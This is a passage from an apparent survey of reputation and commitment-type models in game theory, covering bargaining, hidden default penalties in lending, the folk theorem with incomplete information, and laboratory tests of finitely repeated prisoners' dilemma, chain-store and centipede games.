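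Two variations make the firm's position worse. If the firm must settle with one union before bargaining with the other, it may have to concede at once even when all three players are equally likely to be committed. It may also have to do so if each union sees when the other dispute ends but not who conceded. Committed players never concede, so any settlement makes the other union think the firm is less likely to be committed.

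### Promises that a borrower might break

Commitment can also mean keeping a promise after the other side has acted. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a party who offers a contract and can later break it if the penalty is small enough. Only that party knows the penalty. Li finds that, under certain assumptions, everyone who offers a contract does exactly as well as the party with the smallest penalty would if that penalty were public.

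In Li's main example, a firm offers an interest rate x and an investor decides how much to lend. A loan of L is worth 2L to the firm and costs the investor L + L²/2. The firm owes (1 + x)L. If it does not repay, a court gives the firm's assets, worth θ, to the investor.

If the firm offers interest rate x, an investor who is sure of repayment lends L = x, which leaves the firm with a payoff of x − x². The firm's best rate is then 50%, which gives it a payoff of 0.25 and a debt of 0.75. A firm with assets of 1 would repay this debt, but one with assets of 0.1 would default and lose them. The highest rate the weaker firm can credibly promise is about 9.2%, for a payoff of 0.083.

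Now suppose the investor cannot see the assets, and 80% of firms are strong, with assets of 1, while 20% are weak, with assets of 0.1. The strong firm can no longer offer 50% and get 0.25, because the weak firm would make the same offer and default. Two of the possible equilibria are:

| | Both firms offer 50%; only the strong one repays | Both firms offer 9.2% and repay |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 0.2 | 0.092 |
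| Strong firm's payoff | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| Weak firm's payoff | 0.3 | 0.083 |
| Investor's expected payoff | 0.04 | 0.004 |

Everyone does better in the equilibrium with defaults, but Li rules it out with Cho and Kreps's (1987) Intuitive Criterion. Under this criterion, an observer should not attribute a surprising offer to a type that would lose by making it, no matter what the observer believed, provided some other type could gain.

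Suppose a firm offers 19% instead of 50%. If this convinced the investor that the firm was strong, she would lend 0.19. A strong firm would repay and get 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.154, more than the 0.1 it gets in equilibrium. A weak firm would default and get 2 × 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.28, less than the 0.3 it gets in equilibrium. Only a strong firm could gain from the offer, so the investor must conclude that the firm is strong. A strong firm would therefore make the offer, and the equilibrium breaks down.

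The same kind of deviation removes every equilibrium in which some firms default. In the remaining equilibrium, both firms offer 9.2%. No other offer can identify the strong firm, because a weak firm would gain at least as much as the strong firm from making it. The investor can therefore always attribute an unexpected offer to a weak firm.

The proportion of strong firms makes no difference. If only one firm in a million were weak, the strong firms would still get 0.083 instead of the 0.25 they would get if the investor could see their assets. A tiny doubt again has a large effect, but here the doubt is about whether the firm is weak, and it removes the value of commitment.

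Several assumptions produce this result:

- The firms differ only in what they lose by defaulting. They get the same payoff from any contract they honour.
- A firm that defaults does not care what interest rate it promised. This is why a lower rate can attract firms that will repay without attracting those that will not.
- Larger loans benefit the firm but make default more tempting, and a higher rate makes the investor willing to lend more if she expects repayment.
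- The relationship happens once. Li notes that in earlier models of repeated relationships, private information about commitment does affect the best contract.

The result also depends on the investor treating a surprising offer as deliberate. If she thought a firm had offered 19% by mistake, and that strong and weak firms were equally likely to make such mistakes, she would still believe the firm was strong with probability 0.8. She would then lend only about 0.084, the most a weak firm would repay. A strong firm would get 0.068 instead of 0.1, so the offer of 19% would no longer break the equilibrium with defaults.

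Li extends the result to cases where default destroys value, such as when a government agency fails to pay a supplier and incurs a fine that compensates nobody. In these cases, the result holds for equilibria in which the other side does not randomise. If the parties can also walk away, and the weakest firm's terms are worth less to a firm than no contract, there is no trade, even for firms that could have traded if their assets were public.

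### When a small chance of commitment brings power

In bargaining, a small chance that a player is committed gives that player power if the other side's best response to a committed player is to yield. An outside option can make leaving better than yielding. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) shows that if both players would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand, players who are not committed reveal this as soon as possible.

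Suppose again that both players demand 0.6, but each can leave at any time and get 0.45. A player who became convinced the other was committed would leave rather than accept 0.4. Pretending to be committed would therefore make the other player leave, so normal players agree at once on about half each. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that the option to leave matters most when the only commitment types make aggressive demands. If a player can imitate a type that demands 0.5, the other does better by accepting than by leaving for 0.45.

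Outside options can have a different effect when the buyer's value for the good is private. In *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026), the buyer privately knows both this value and an outside option, and either the buyer or the seller may be committed to a fixed price. When there are many possible values and commitment types, and the probability of commitment approaches zero, the seller sets a price below the higher of the lowest possible outside option and half the lowest possible value. The buyer immediately accepts this price or leaves for the outside option.

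Some bargaining power remains even if the players do not correctly anticipate each other's strategies. Fanning and Wolitzky report a 2012 result by Wolitzky for a player who announces a series of demands and becomes committed to it with probability ε. Against an uncommitted opponent who is assumed only to be rational, the player can guarantee a share of 1/(1 − ln ε) by asking for more as time passes, to make up for the delay. This share approaches zero very slowly as ε does. It is about 18% when ε is 0.01 and about 7% when ε is one in a million.

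The bargaining and debt models also differ in when evidence of commitment arrives. A bargainer who holds out gives up an immediate settlement, and a normal one is more likely to have conceded the longer the delay, so the opponent can learn from the delay before deciding whether to yield. In the debt model, a weak firm loses nothing by offering the same interest rate as a strong one, and the investor learns whether the firm will repay only after she has lent the money.

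A credit rating can provide evidence earlier, but in Li's model it helps a firm only by ruling out the weakest firms it might be confused with. If a rating certified that a firm had assets of at least 0.3, every firm with that rating, even one with assets of 1, could credibly offer about 24% and get a payoff of 0.18.

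## Does the choice of type decide the result?

An obvious objection to models with commitment types is that a theorist can choose the result by choosing the type. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, for example, a small probability that a player is committed to tit-for-tat leads to long cooperation, while a small probability that a player always cooperates changes nothing.

In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved how widely the result can vary with the choice of type. The target can be any pair of average payoffs that two players could reach together and that gives each more than he can guarantee himself. If the game is repeated often enough, the theorist can find a commitment type, with a probability as small as she likes, that allows a sequential equilibrium with average payoffs close to the target. With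 three or more players, the result needs an extra condition on the payoffs.

### One dilemma, several answers

The simplest version of their construction works in the prisoners' dilemma. Suppose each player is a commitment type with probability 0.1. This type follows an agreed plan as long as both players have followed it, and defects forever once either player departs from it. As before, each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5.

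Suppose the plan is for both players to cooperate, and n rounds are left. A normal player who defects gets at most 1.5 now and 0 afterwards. If he instead cooperates until the other player defects, he gets n against the commitment type and at least −0.5 against the normal type. His expected payoff is at least 0.1n − 0.45, which exceeds 1.5 once n is 20 or more. So both normal players follow the plan until fewer than 20 rounds are left.

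The plan could instead be for player 2 to cooperate in every round while player 1 cooperates only in every second round. Player 2 then averages only 0.25 per round, so she needs more rounds to make following the plan worthwhile. The condition becomes 0.025n − 0.45 > 1.5, which requires at least 79 rounds. Player 1 gains more from this plan and needs fewer rounds.

| Plan of the commitment types | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff | Rounds left that are enough for normal players to follow the plan |
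|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Player 1 defects every second round | 1.25 | 0.25 | 79 |
| Player 2 defects every second round | 0.25 | 1.25 | 79 |
| Both always defect | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row has the same stage payoffs and the same 10% doubt. Over 1,000 rounds, the theorist can make either player the exploiter by changing what the commitment types do.

Under the folk theorem, a similar result for games that never end, almost any such payoffs are possible in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small doubt in a long finite game allows the same range if the theorist may vary the type, although such a doubt had seemed to give a single prediction. Benoît and Krishna (1998) later derived the folk theorems for finite and infinite games, including those with incomplete information, from one central result.

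The theorem is weaker than the objection in that it shows only that some equilibrium has the chosen payoffs, not that every equilibrium does. The result for tit-for-tat is stronger, because the normal player imitates that type in every sequential equilibrium until a final phase of limited length.

### Payoffs worse than the one-round equilibrium

Permanent defection is a useful threat only if following the plan gives each player more than 0. More generally, the threat of returning to a one-round equilibrium cannot make a player accept less than that equilibrium would give him, because he would do better by triggering it. To support payoffs that low, Fudenberg and Maskin need a harsher punishment and a more elaborate type.

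Suppose two firms each choose to produce a whole number of units from 0 to 12. Production is free, and the price is 12 minus total output but never below zero. In the one-round equilibrium, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose the plan is for firm 1 to produce 6 and firm 2 to produce 3, so that they earn 18 and 9. Firm 2 earns less than in the one-round equilibrium, but more than the 0 it would earn if firm 1 produced 12.

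The construction divides the game into three phases:

- In the main phase, both firms follow the plan. If either departs from it, both produce 12 for four rounds and then return to the plan. A departure during the punishment starts it again.
- In a transition of four rounds, any punishment already under way continues, but a new departure brings no immediate response.
- In the final phase, both firms normally produce 4. If a firm departed from the plan during the transition, however, the other firm's commitment type produces 12 in every remaining round.

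In the main phase, a firm that departs from the plan earns at most 36 once, then 0 for four rounds, whereas even firm 2 would earn 45 over those five rounds by following the plan. In the transition, a firm could gain at most 4 × 36 = 144 by departing. If the commitment type has a probability of 0.1, departing also lowers the firm's expected payoff by 1.6 in each round of the final phase, so a final phase of 91 rounds is long enough to prevent departures. In a game of 1,000 rounds, firm 2 averages about 9.6 and firm 1 about 17.8, and these averages move towards 9 and 18 as the game gets longer.

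The theorist also chooses what players believe after a surprise. If a firm deviates during the transition, its rival concludes that the firm is the commitment type and expects it to produce 4 in the final phase. A normal rival then does best by producing 4 too. Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that the theorem would fail if the rival concluded that the firm was normal.

David Kreps objected to these beliefs because the commitment type prefers to follow the plan, so a departure seems more likely to come from a normal player. Fudenberg and Maskin responded by changing the type so that it occasionally departs from the plan during the transition. Normal players never do so in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule identifies anyone who departs as the commitment type. This removes the arbitrary belief, but only by adding another convenient assumption about how the type behaves.

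Fudenberg and Maskin still see a use for such models. A theorist can argue for or against an equilibrium by asking how believable the type that supports it is. This requires some standard for judging types, such as allowing only those whose behaviour follows from ordinary payoffs.

### Types with ordinary payoffs

In a repeated game, a player's total payoff is normally the sum of his payoffs in the separate rounds. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that if a type knows its payoffs and they have this form, it can be committed only to always cooperating or always defecting in the repeated prisoners' dilemma. It cannot be committed to tit-for-tat, which in the last round copies the other player's move from the round before. The last round's payoffs don't depend on that earlier move, so a player who strictly prefers to cooperate after one history also prefers to cooperate after the other, if he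 expects the other player to make the same move in the last round.

Neither of the two possible commitments helps the normal player 1. If player 2 thinks player 1 always cooperates, she does best by defecting, so the normal player 1 gains nothing by imitating that type. The chain store does not have this problem, because an incumbent that enjoys fighting can fight in every town. The firm that always exerts high effort does not have it either.

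Kreps and colleagues also analyzed a second model of the prisoners' dilemma, which has no tit-for-tat type. Each player thinks there is a small probability that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. Such a player does better by cooperating with a cooperator than by defecting. In one sequential equilibrium, both players cooperate until the last few rounds. If either defects earlier, the other concludes that the defector has the ordinary payoffs, and both defect from then on.

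In this model, cooperation requires each player to be unsure of the other's payoffs. If everyone knows that player 1 has the ordinary payoffs, he will defect in the last round whatever has happened. Player 2 will then defect too, even if she enjoys mutual cooperation, because cooperating against a defector gives her less than 0. Nothing in the previous round can change this, so cooperation unravels as it does when both players' payoffs are known.

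Even with doubt on both sides, cooperation is only one possible equilibrium. Suppose a player who enjoys cooperation gets 0.8 from defecting against a cooperator and still gets −0.5 from cooperating against a defector. In the last round, she cooperates only if she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability at least 5/7. If everyone expects defection, both types defect in every round, and their expectations are correct. Kreps and colleagues note that multiple equilibria remain even if beliefs off the equilibrium path must be plausible. Their tit-for-tat type removes the equilibrium of constant defection, but ordinary, known payoffs cannot produce that type.

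### Rational twins

*Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games* offers a way to recover tit-for-tat. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that every plan in a finitely repeated game has a rational "twin", a player who can choose any action, maximises the sum of his payoffs over the rounds, and knows that everyone else does the same. Yet following the plan is his only rationalizable choice, at least as long as he has not already departed from it. Unlike an ordinary player, he does not know his own payoffs.

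A simple kind of twin knows that his payoff depends only on his own action but must learn from others which action is better, so his plan must make sense for someone who is learning. He could not cooperate in the first round and then defect regardless of what he saw, because if he was sure he would want to defect later, he should defect from the start. He could play tit-for-tat, because its next move always depends on what the other player does.

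For other plans, Weinstein and Yildiz combine learning with rewards. In a game of 100 rounds with two actions, we can give the twin a payoff in each round that has two parts:

- He gets 0.005 if he takes the action that suits him, but he does not initially know which action this is.
- He gets 0.995 if the other player takes an action that rewards him.

The player believes that if he follows the plan to the end, he is certain to be rewarded in the last round. If he departs earlier, his chance of that reward is at most one half, so he loses at least 0.4975 on average. Departing in the first round could gain him at most 0.495 over the other 99 rounds, from actions that happened to suit him. This is less than he would lose, so he follows the plan. In the last round, he can earn no further reward, but the other player's moves have revealed which action suits him. The theorist chooses the player's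 beliefs so that the plan prescribes this action.

These beliefs require many further types of the other player, which reward him in different ways and can all be extremely unlikely. Let ε be the probability that a normal player 2 assigns to the twin, and let ε′ be the probability that at least one player is not normal, which can be any number between ε and 1.

| Who is playing | Probability | With ε = 1% and ε′ = 1.01% |
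|---|---|---|
| Two normal players | 1 − ε′ | 98.99% |
| The twin and a normal player 2 | ε(1 − ε′)/(1 − ε) | 0.9999% |
| Types that support the twin's beliefs | (ε′ − ε)/(1 − ε) | 0.0101% |

The twin thinks player 2 is at least 99% likely to be normal. But the construction sets all his payoffs to zero when player 2 is normal, so his choice depends only on what happens when player 2 is not normal, however unlikely that is. In that case, the plan is strictly best.

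Normal players see no difference between this game and one with a committed type. A normal player 2 still thinks there is a 1% chance that she faces someone who will play tit-for-tat, and a normal player 1 is certain that player 2 is normal. The normal players' sequential equilibria are therefore the same in both games, if player 2 treats any move no other type would make as proof that player 1 is normal. Weinstein and Yildiz extend the result to any number of players and to randomised plans. They add that an experimenter who saw only the players' moves could not distinguish the two models, because the predicted frequencies can be arbitrarily close.

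The twins resolve the complaint that reputation effects depend on irrational players, but not the complaint that the choice of type is arbitrary, because every plan has a twin, including the plans that let one player exploit the other. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that their models are as sensitive to the choice of types as the original models.

They also admit that the construction relies on players who do not know their own payoffs, whereas most models of reputation assume that players do. If every player knows his own payoffs, rational types can still reproduce some plans beyond the simplest ones, but it is not known whether they can reproduce all plans. The twin's payoffs also could not depend on whether his opponent is normal, so the theorist would need another way to keep the supporting types rare. The result therefore concerns the broad doubts that Levine and colleagues considered,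 in which one player's type can give information about another's payoffs.

### When payoffs can vary only a little

The twin is unlikely, but his payoffs are very different from a normal player's. Weinstein and Yildiz also consider the case where everyone knows that all types have nearly the original payoffs. They find that the repeated game then has a unique sequential equilibrium if the game played in each round is dominance-solvable, meaning that repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions leaves each player with one action. In this equilibrium, every type takes that action in every round.

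In the prisoners' dilemma above, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. If every payoff in every version differs from the original by less than 0.25, defection remains strictly better in a single round for every type. Backward induction from the last round then rules out cooperation earlier in the game.

Unlike the earlier limit on ε, which shrinks as the game grows longer, this argument holds for any number of rounds, however likely the unusual versions are. Slightly unusual payoffs cannot sustain cooperation even if everyone is certain to have them, whereas a one-in-a-thousand chance of a tit-for-tat player can do so in a long enough game. To defend a reputation effect in this game, a theorist must therefore argue that some people may have very different motives or beliefs, not merely that nobody's payoffs are known exactly.

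### Several types at once

A theorist who cannot justify a single type might include many and look for conclusions that do not depend on the full list. For example, Levine and Fudenberg's lower bound on a patient player's payoff against short-lived opponents holds whatever other types are possible.

The bound is less useful in the prisoners' dilemma, where both players stay for the whole game. Weinstein and Yildiz note that the best single action to commit to is defection, which a normal player can choose without a reputation. Imitating a type that always defects guarantees a payoff of 0, while adding a tit-for-tat type can raise the payoff almost to 1. Conclusions about two long-lived players are more robust in Abreu and Gul's bargaining model. If commitment is rare and players can imitate nearly every possible demand, the division depends little on the types' exact probabilities.

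When there are several commitment types, a normal player may also divide its imitation among them. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) gives an example based on the chain store. The incumbent is normal with probability 3/5 and is each of three commitment types with probability 2/15. Each commitment type always makes a different threat, while a normal incumbent can make any of the threats or accommodate.

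A rival sees this choice and then stays or leaves. Staying gives her 1 if the incumbent is normal and −1 if it is committed. She can leave in three ways, each suited to one commitment type. Leaving in the right way gives her 0, and leaving in the wrong way gives her −1 if the incumbent is committed. A normal incumbent gets 2 from accommodating, 4 from a threat that makes her leave, and 1 from a threat that does not.

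If the normal incumbent makes threat j with probability xⱼ, and the type that always makes this threat has probability πⱼ, the rival is willing to randomise after the threat when

(3/5)xⱼ = πⱼ.

With πⱼ = 2/15, this gives xⱼ = 2/9, so the normal incumbent makes each threat with probability 2/9 and accommodates with probability 1/3. After any threat, the rival thinks the incumbent is equally likely to be normal or committed. She stays with probability 2/3, which gives the normal incumbent an average payoff of (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2, the same as it gets from accommodating. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that no other equilibrium exists.

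The normal incumbent imitates each type in proportion to its prior probability. If the three types had probabilities of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05 instead, the normal incumbent would make their threats with probabilities of 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12. It would still accommodate one third of the time and earn 2. Both figures would also be the same with a single commitment type of probability 0.4.

The incumbent also does not imitate a type more often when its threat is more profitable. If one successful threat were worth 6 instead of 4, the incumbent would still make it with the same probability, because that probability keeps the rival indifferent between leaving and staying. The rival would leave after that threat one fifth of the time instead of one third. To predict how often the incumbent accommodates in this game, a theorist needs to know the total probability of commitment, but not how it is split among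 the threats. This result depends on the rival moving only once, so that she has no later punishment to fear.

The exact division may be hard for players to reach by trial and error. Sahitaj and colleagues tested four learning algorithms on the game, and three never came close to the equilibrium. The fourth, which predicts the next change in payoffs, reached it in every run that started nearby and in 82% of those that started at a random point, although many runs took thousands of steps.

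### Reasons to expect a particular type

The remaining way to limit the theorist's choice of types is to find out which types people consider possible. Kreps and colleagues defend tit-for-tat as a strikingly simple and natural strategy, and note that it won Robert Axelrod's prisoners' dilemma tournament. Because it is simple, a player could more plausibly suspect an opponent of playing it than of following a three-phase plan with a special punishment for departures in the second phase.

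The tournament is weaker evidence. Tit-for-tat's win showed that it performed well against the other entries, but not that an ordinary player expects to meet someone committed to it. The early experiments on cooperation do not establish which types players expect either, because the model was designed to explain those results, and Fudenberg and Maskin's types could produce the same cooperation. To distinguish between the explanations, an experimenter would have to measure players' beliefs about types directly, or introduce a known type and see whether behaviour changes as the model predicts.

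## Do people in experiments behave as the models predict?

In laboratory games, people tend to cooperate, repay or fight early in a series and stop near the end, much as reputation models predict. But they also do this when the experimenter has introduced no commitment type, and they often respond to changes in the game in ways the models do not predict. In the most direct tests, the experimenter creates a commitment type by giving a participant, with a known probability, payoffs that favour a fixed plan.

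### Borrowers who may prefer to repay

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) uses an eight-period lending game. In each period, a lender decides whether to lend, and if so, the borrower repays or defaults. Most borrowers earn more by defaulting, but with a small probability set by the experimenters, a borrower earns more by repaying. In sequential equilibrium, ordinary borrowers repay at first and default more and more often as the end approaches.

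After many repetitions of the eight-period game, people played roughly as the model predicts, except that borrowers repaid more often and for longer. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference by assuming that lenders assigned an additional probability of 0.17 to the borrower preferring to repay. They called this a "homemade" prior because participants brought it with them to the experiment.

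A prior of 0.17 is large enough to matter in a short game. In Kreps and Wilson's chain-store solution with b = 1/2, it keeps rivals out of the first six of eight towns, but the first rival enters if the prior is 0.001. Experiments with eight or ten periods can therefore test the effect of a substantial doubt, but not the more striking claim about tiny doubts in very long games.

A prior chosen to fit the data proves little unless it also fits new data. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) reports that Camerer and Weigelt ran further sessions in which every borrower had the ordinary payoffs. The new results were close to the equilibrium they calculated for a prior of 17%.

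In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Ochs and Neral (1992) obtained results similar to Camerer and Weigelt's with the same parameters. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, participants responded systematically in a direction the theory did not predict. Homemade priors of Camerer and Weigelt's kind could not explain this, and the prior Ochs and Neral estimated from their own data was inconsistent with Camerer and Weigelt's estimate.

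The chain-store model shows why changing payoffs is a demanding test. An entrant who is indifferent between entering and staying out will stay out with probability 1/a, where a is the incumbent's payoff if she stays out. Doubling a from 1.5 to 3 should therefore reduce this probability from 2/3 to 1/3, because a smaller chance of deterrence is then enough to make the incumbent willing to fight. But the entrant's own payoffs have not changed and she is still indifferent, so she has no incentive to change her behaviour.

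### Price wars without a tough type

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game itself. A monopolist, either weak (the normal type) or strong (the tough type), faced a series of different entrants over eight periods.

In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, whether or not the experimenters had included any strong monopolists. The results contradict several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions and differ in important ways from the predictions of more general sequential equilibrium models. Entrants may have brought their own beliefs about monopolists to the laboratory, as Camerer and Weigelt's lenders seem to have done about borrowers, but Cox and colleagues note that such homemade beliefs cannot account for these discrepancies.

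In the chain-store and buyer–seller experiments of *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building*, a single opponent who played repeatedly challenged the player with a reputation significantly more often than a series of opponents who each played once. In theory, an incumbent's reputation works equally well against both.

The proposed explanation is that real players randomise less than the equilibrium requires, so their past behaviour is a better guide to what they will do next. An entrant has to risk a fight to learn how the incumbent behaves. A long-run entrant has more reason to take that risk than an entrant who plays once, because she can use what she learns herself instead of only informing later entrants.

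### A computer that plays tit-for-tat

Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) by telling some participants that they might face a computer playing tit-for-tat. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one player defected, the defector got 12 and the cooperator 0.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the four treatments, each with 200 choices per person:

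| Treatment | Games | Chance of facing the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer50 | 20 games of 10 rounds | 50% |
| Partners | 20 games of 10 rounds | 0 |
| Computer0 | 20 games of 10 rounds | 0.1% |
| Strangers | 200 games of 1 round | 0 |

The treatments appear in order of average cooperation, from highest to lowest. Partners and Computer0 did not differ significantly, but both had significantly less cooperation than Computer50 and significantly more than Strangers. By the end of the sessions with ten-round games, over 60% of participants cooperated in the first round and over 50% did so for at least six rounds, but under 10% cooperated in the last round. Among strangers, the rate was below 30% in the last ten games.

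People clearly responded to a 50% chance of meeting the computer, but they may not have been imitating it. Suppose a player believes that any human opponent will always defect. If he cooperates until his opponent defects, he gets 70 from the computer and 36 from a human, an average of 53. If he always defects, he averages 44. He should therefore cooperate even if he does not care about his reputation.

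With a 0.1% chance of meeting the computer, the same player would get about 36 by cooperating and 40 by defecting. Participants in that treatment nevertheless cooperated about as much as those who knew they would meet only humans. Their expectations about other people must have mattered much more than the probability the experimenters added.

Players may have been right to think that an opponent might be a cooperative type. Some strangers continued to cooperate even after 200 games in which they could not build a reputation, and Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people really are altruistic.

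Average cooperation rates do not show how many people are building reputations. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which only 25% of participants behaved as the reputation model predicts. They also describe a study by Reuben and Suetens in which players could make their choice depend on whether the current round was the last. Among second movers who cooperated, between a third and two-thirds did so only when the game would continue, which suggests a strategic motive.

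### Moving the stakes from one round to the next

In a game with only two rounds, the tit-for-tat model makes a precise prediction that can be checked without knowing each player's beliefs. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) matched 110 students in 1,100 such games, with no pair meeting twice. In each round, a player either took x points for himself or gave 3x points to the other player. Taking always earned him x more, so each round was a prisoners' dilemma. The values of x in the two rounds, x₁ and x₂, were drawn at random but always added up to 10.

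A normal player who gives in the first round loses x₁. In return, he gets 3x₂ in the second round if the other player is a tit-for-tat type, and nothing extra if she is normal, because normal players always take in the last round. If the probability of the tit-for-tat type is ε, he should give in the first round when

3εx₂ > x₁.

With ε = 0.1, this requires x₂ to be above about 7.7. Everyone should give during the first round if x₂ is above that level, and only the tit-for-tat types should if it is below.

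| Value of x₂ | Predicted giving in round 1, ε = 0.1 | Actual giving in round 1 | Actual giving in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| 3 | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 5 | 10% | 42% | 14% |
| 6 | 10% | 55% | 16% |
| 7 | 10% | 67% | 13% |
| 8 | 100% | 76% | 14% |
| 9 | 100% | 78% | 8% |

Participants gave more in the first round as the second became more valuable, as the model predicts, but the increase was gradual rather than the predicted jump. Changing ε would move the jump but not smooth it out. Andreoni and Samuelson explain the gradual increase by assuming a continuous range of types, who differ in how likely the other player must be to cooperate before they want to cooperate too.

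Many participants seem to have cooperated in the first round in order to defect in the second. Of the 311 games in which both players gave in the first round, both took in the second in 61%, and both gave again in only 10%. But the 38% in the table's top row suggests that people also gave more readily when it cost little. Neither the two-type model nor Andreoni and Samuelson's own model predicts this.

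The players' combined earnings averaged 32.7 points when x₂ was 6, the highest of any division of the stakes, and 24.2, the lowest, when all the stakes were in the second round. A small first round let players show at little risk that they might cooperate, while leaving enough at stake in the second to make this worthwhile.

### What people learn from playing again

If people gradually learn backward induction, cooperation should break down earlier as they gain experience. The early evidence was contradictory. In Selten and Stoecker's (1986) ten-round games, the average round in which players planned their first defection fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. In two of Andreoni and Miller's treatments, the first defection shifted later with experience, from before round 2 to after round 5.

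Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data on 340 people from five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which each person played 20 or 30 games. They found that many people at first switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. With experience, they adopted threshold strategies, cooperating until a chosen round, or until someone defected, and then defecting for the rest of the game.

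In the first game of experiments with at least eight rounds, less than half of play fitted a threshold strategy. By the last game, more than three-quarters did in all but one treatment. The shift to threshold strategies reduced haphazard early defections, so the average first defection could come later even while people were choosing earlier thresholds. In an eight-round game with payoffs favourable to cooperation, the round in which initial cooperation most often broke down moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

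A simple calculation predicts how many people cooperate in the first round. Suppose a player thinks that her opponent either always defects or cooperates until someone defects. In the earlier notation, where a is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator and b the payoff from cooperating against a defector, she does better by cooperating in the same conditional way if the probability of a cooperative opponent is above

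−b / (N − a − b),

where N is the number of rounds. With a = 2 and b = −1.42, this is about 42% in a four-round game and 19% in an eight-round game. First-round cooperation was mostly between 40% and 60% in the four-round game, but rose to nearly 90% in the eight-round game.

Embrey and colleagues also made the payoffs of an eight-round game less favourable, so that cooperating required the same belief about the opponent as in the four-round game. First-round cooperation was then statistically indistinguishable between the two games. People therefore do not seem to cooperate more in longer games just because backward induction takes more steps, since a longer game also makes it more valuable to find a cooperative opponent.

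Embrey and colleagues tested whether a few cooperative people keep everyone else cooperating by estimating a learning model for each participant and simulating many more games. Removing the most cooperative participants seemed to have only a limited effect on how fast cooperation unravelled. In the favourable eight-round game, cooperation kept declining very slowly and had not disappeared after 1,000 simulated games, while in the other three versions it soon fell below 10%.

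Cooperative types played a larger role in a longer experiment. Embrey and colleagues describe a study by Mao and colleagues in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. Players defected earlier as they gained experience, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of participants never defected first, even when this cost them a significant amount. If this estimate is typical, cooperative types are too common in such games to count as small-probability types.

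### The centipede game

Backward induction predicts that the first player in the centipede game stops at once. Embrey and colleagues report that in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiments, published in 1992, less than 10% of players stopped at once even after ten games, and less than 2% did in a longer version. Most people learned to stop earlier, but some never stopped despite many opportunities. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore added to the model a small proportion of altruists, who always pass, and found that it could then explain many features of the data.

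A small proportion of altruists can be enough to make selfish players pass, because passing may bring a large gain. Suppose a selfish player can stop and take 4. If she passes, she gets 2 if her opponent stops next and at least 16 if he passes. She should pass if the chance that he will pass is above 1/7. If 5% of opponents are altruists, she should pass if about one in ten selfish opponents also pass, and they have a reason to do so if their own opponents might pass later.

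Other economists attribute the same behaviour to limited reasoning. Embrey and colleagues cite several studies that apply level-k models, in which each player assumes that others reason one step less than she does. If the least sophisticated players always pass, a player one step above them stops at her last turn, an opponent who expects this stops one turn earlier, and so on. A long game can then continue for many turns even if everyone is selfish and nobody tries to seem altruistic. Both accounts predict that players pass at first and then stop, so later experiments have tried to distinguish them by studying how beliefs about the opponent affect play.

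### When the past reveals the type

Cox and colleagues tested the reputation model by removing the uncertainty it depends on. They used Andreoni and Miller's payoffs in a ten-round prisoners' dilemma, but had one player move first in each round. In the last round, the first mover should cooperate only if he thinks the second mover is a tit-for-tat type with probability at least 4/7. The threshold is (4/7)² with two rounds left, (4/7)³ with three, and so on, down to about 0.4% with ten. A first mover who initially puts this probability at 10% should cooperate for certain in the first six rounds. But if he knows that the second mover is normal, he should never cooperate.

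In the experiment, 264 students played five games against different opponents and then, if they agreed to stay, five more against new ones. During the first five games, they did not know that later opponents might see what they had done, so they had no reason to protect a record. In one treatment, both players could see each other's record in the second set of games. In the other, only the first mover's record was visible.

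| | Games 1–5 | Games 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| First mover cooperates, second mover's record hidden | 43.2% | 53.4% |
| First mover cooperates, second mover's record visible | 42.9% | 60.9% |
| Second mover would return cooperation, record hidden | 56.4% | 67.5% |
| Second mover would return cooperation, record visible | 57.0% | 73.1% |

Making second movers' records visible should have lowered cooperation by revealing that they were normal, but cooperation was higher than when the records were hidden. The difference in average cooperation is only suggestive (two-sided p = 0.126 for first movers and 0.141 for second movers). The evidence from the first round is stronger. When records were visible, 87% of first movers usually cooperated in that round, compared with 65% when they were hidden (p = 0.007).

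Second movers' records affected whether first movers trusted them. First movers who had usually opened with cooperation became much less willing to do so with a second mover whose record showed early defections. But those who had rarely trusted anyone became more cooperative after seeing that a second mover had returned cooperation for several rounds before defecting, even though the defection proved that she was not a tit-for-tat type.

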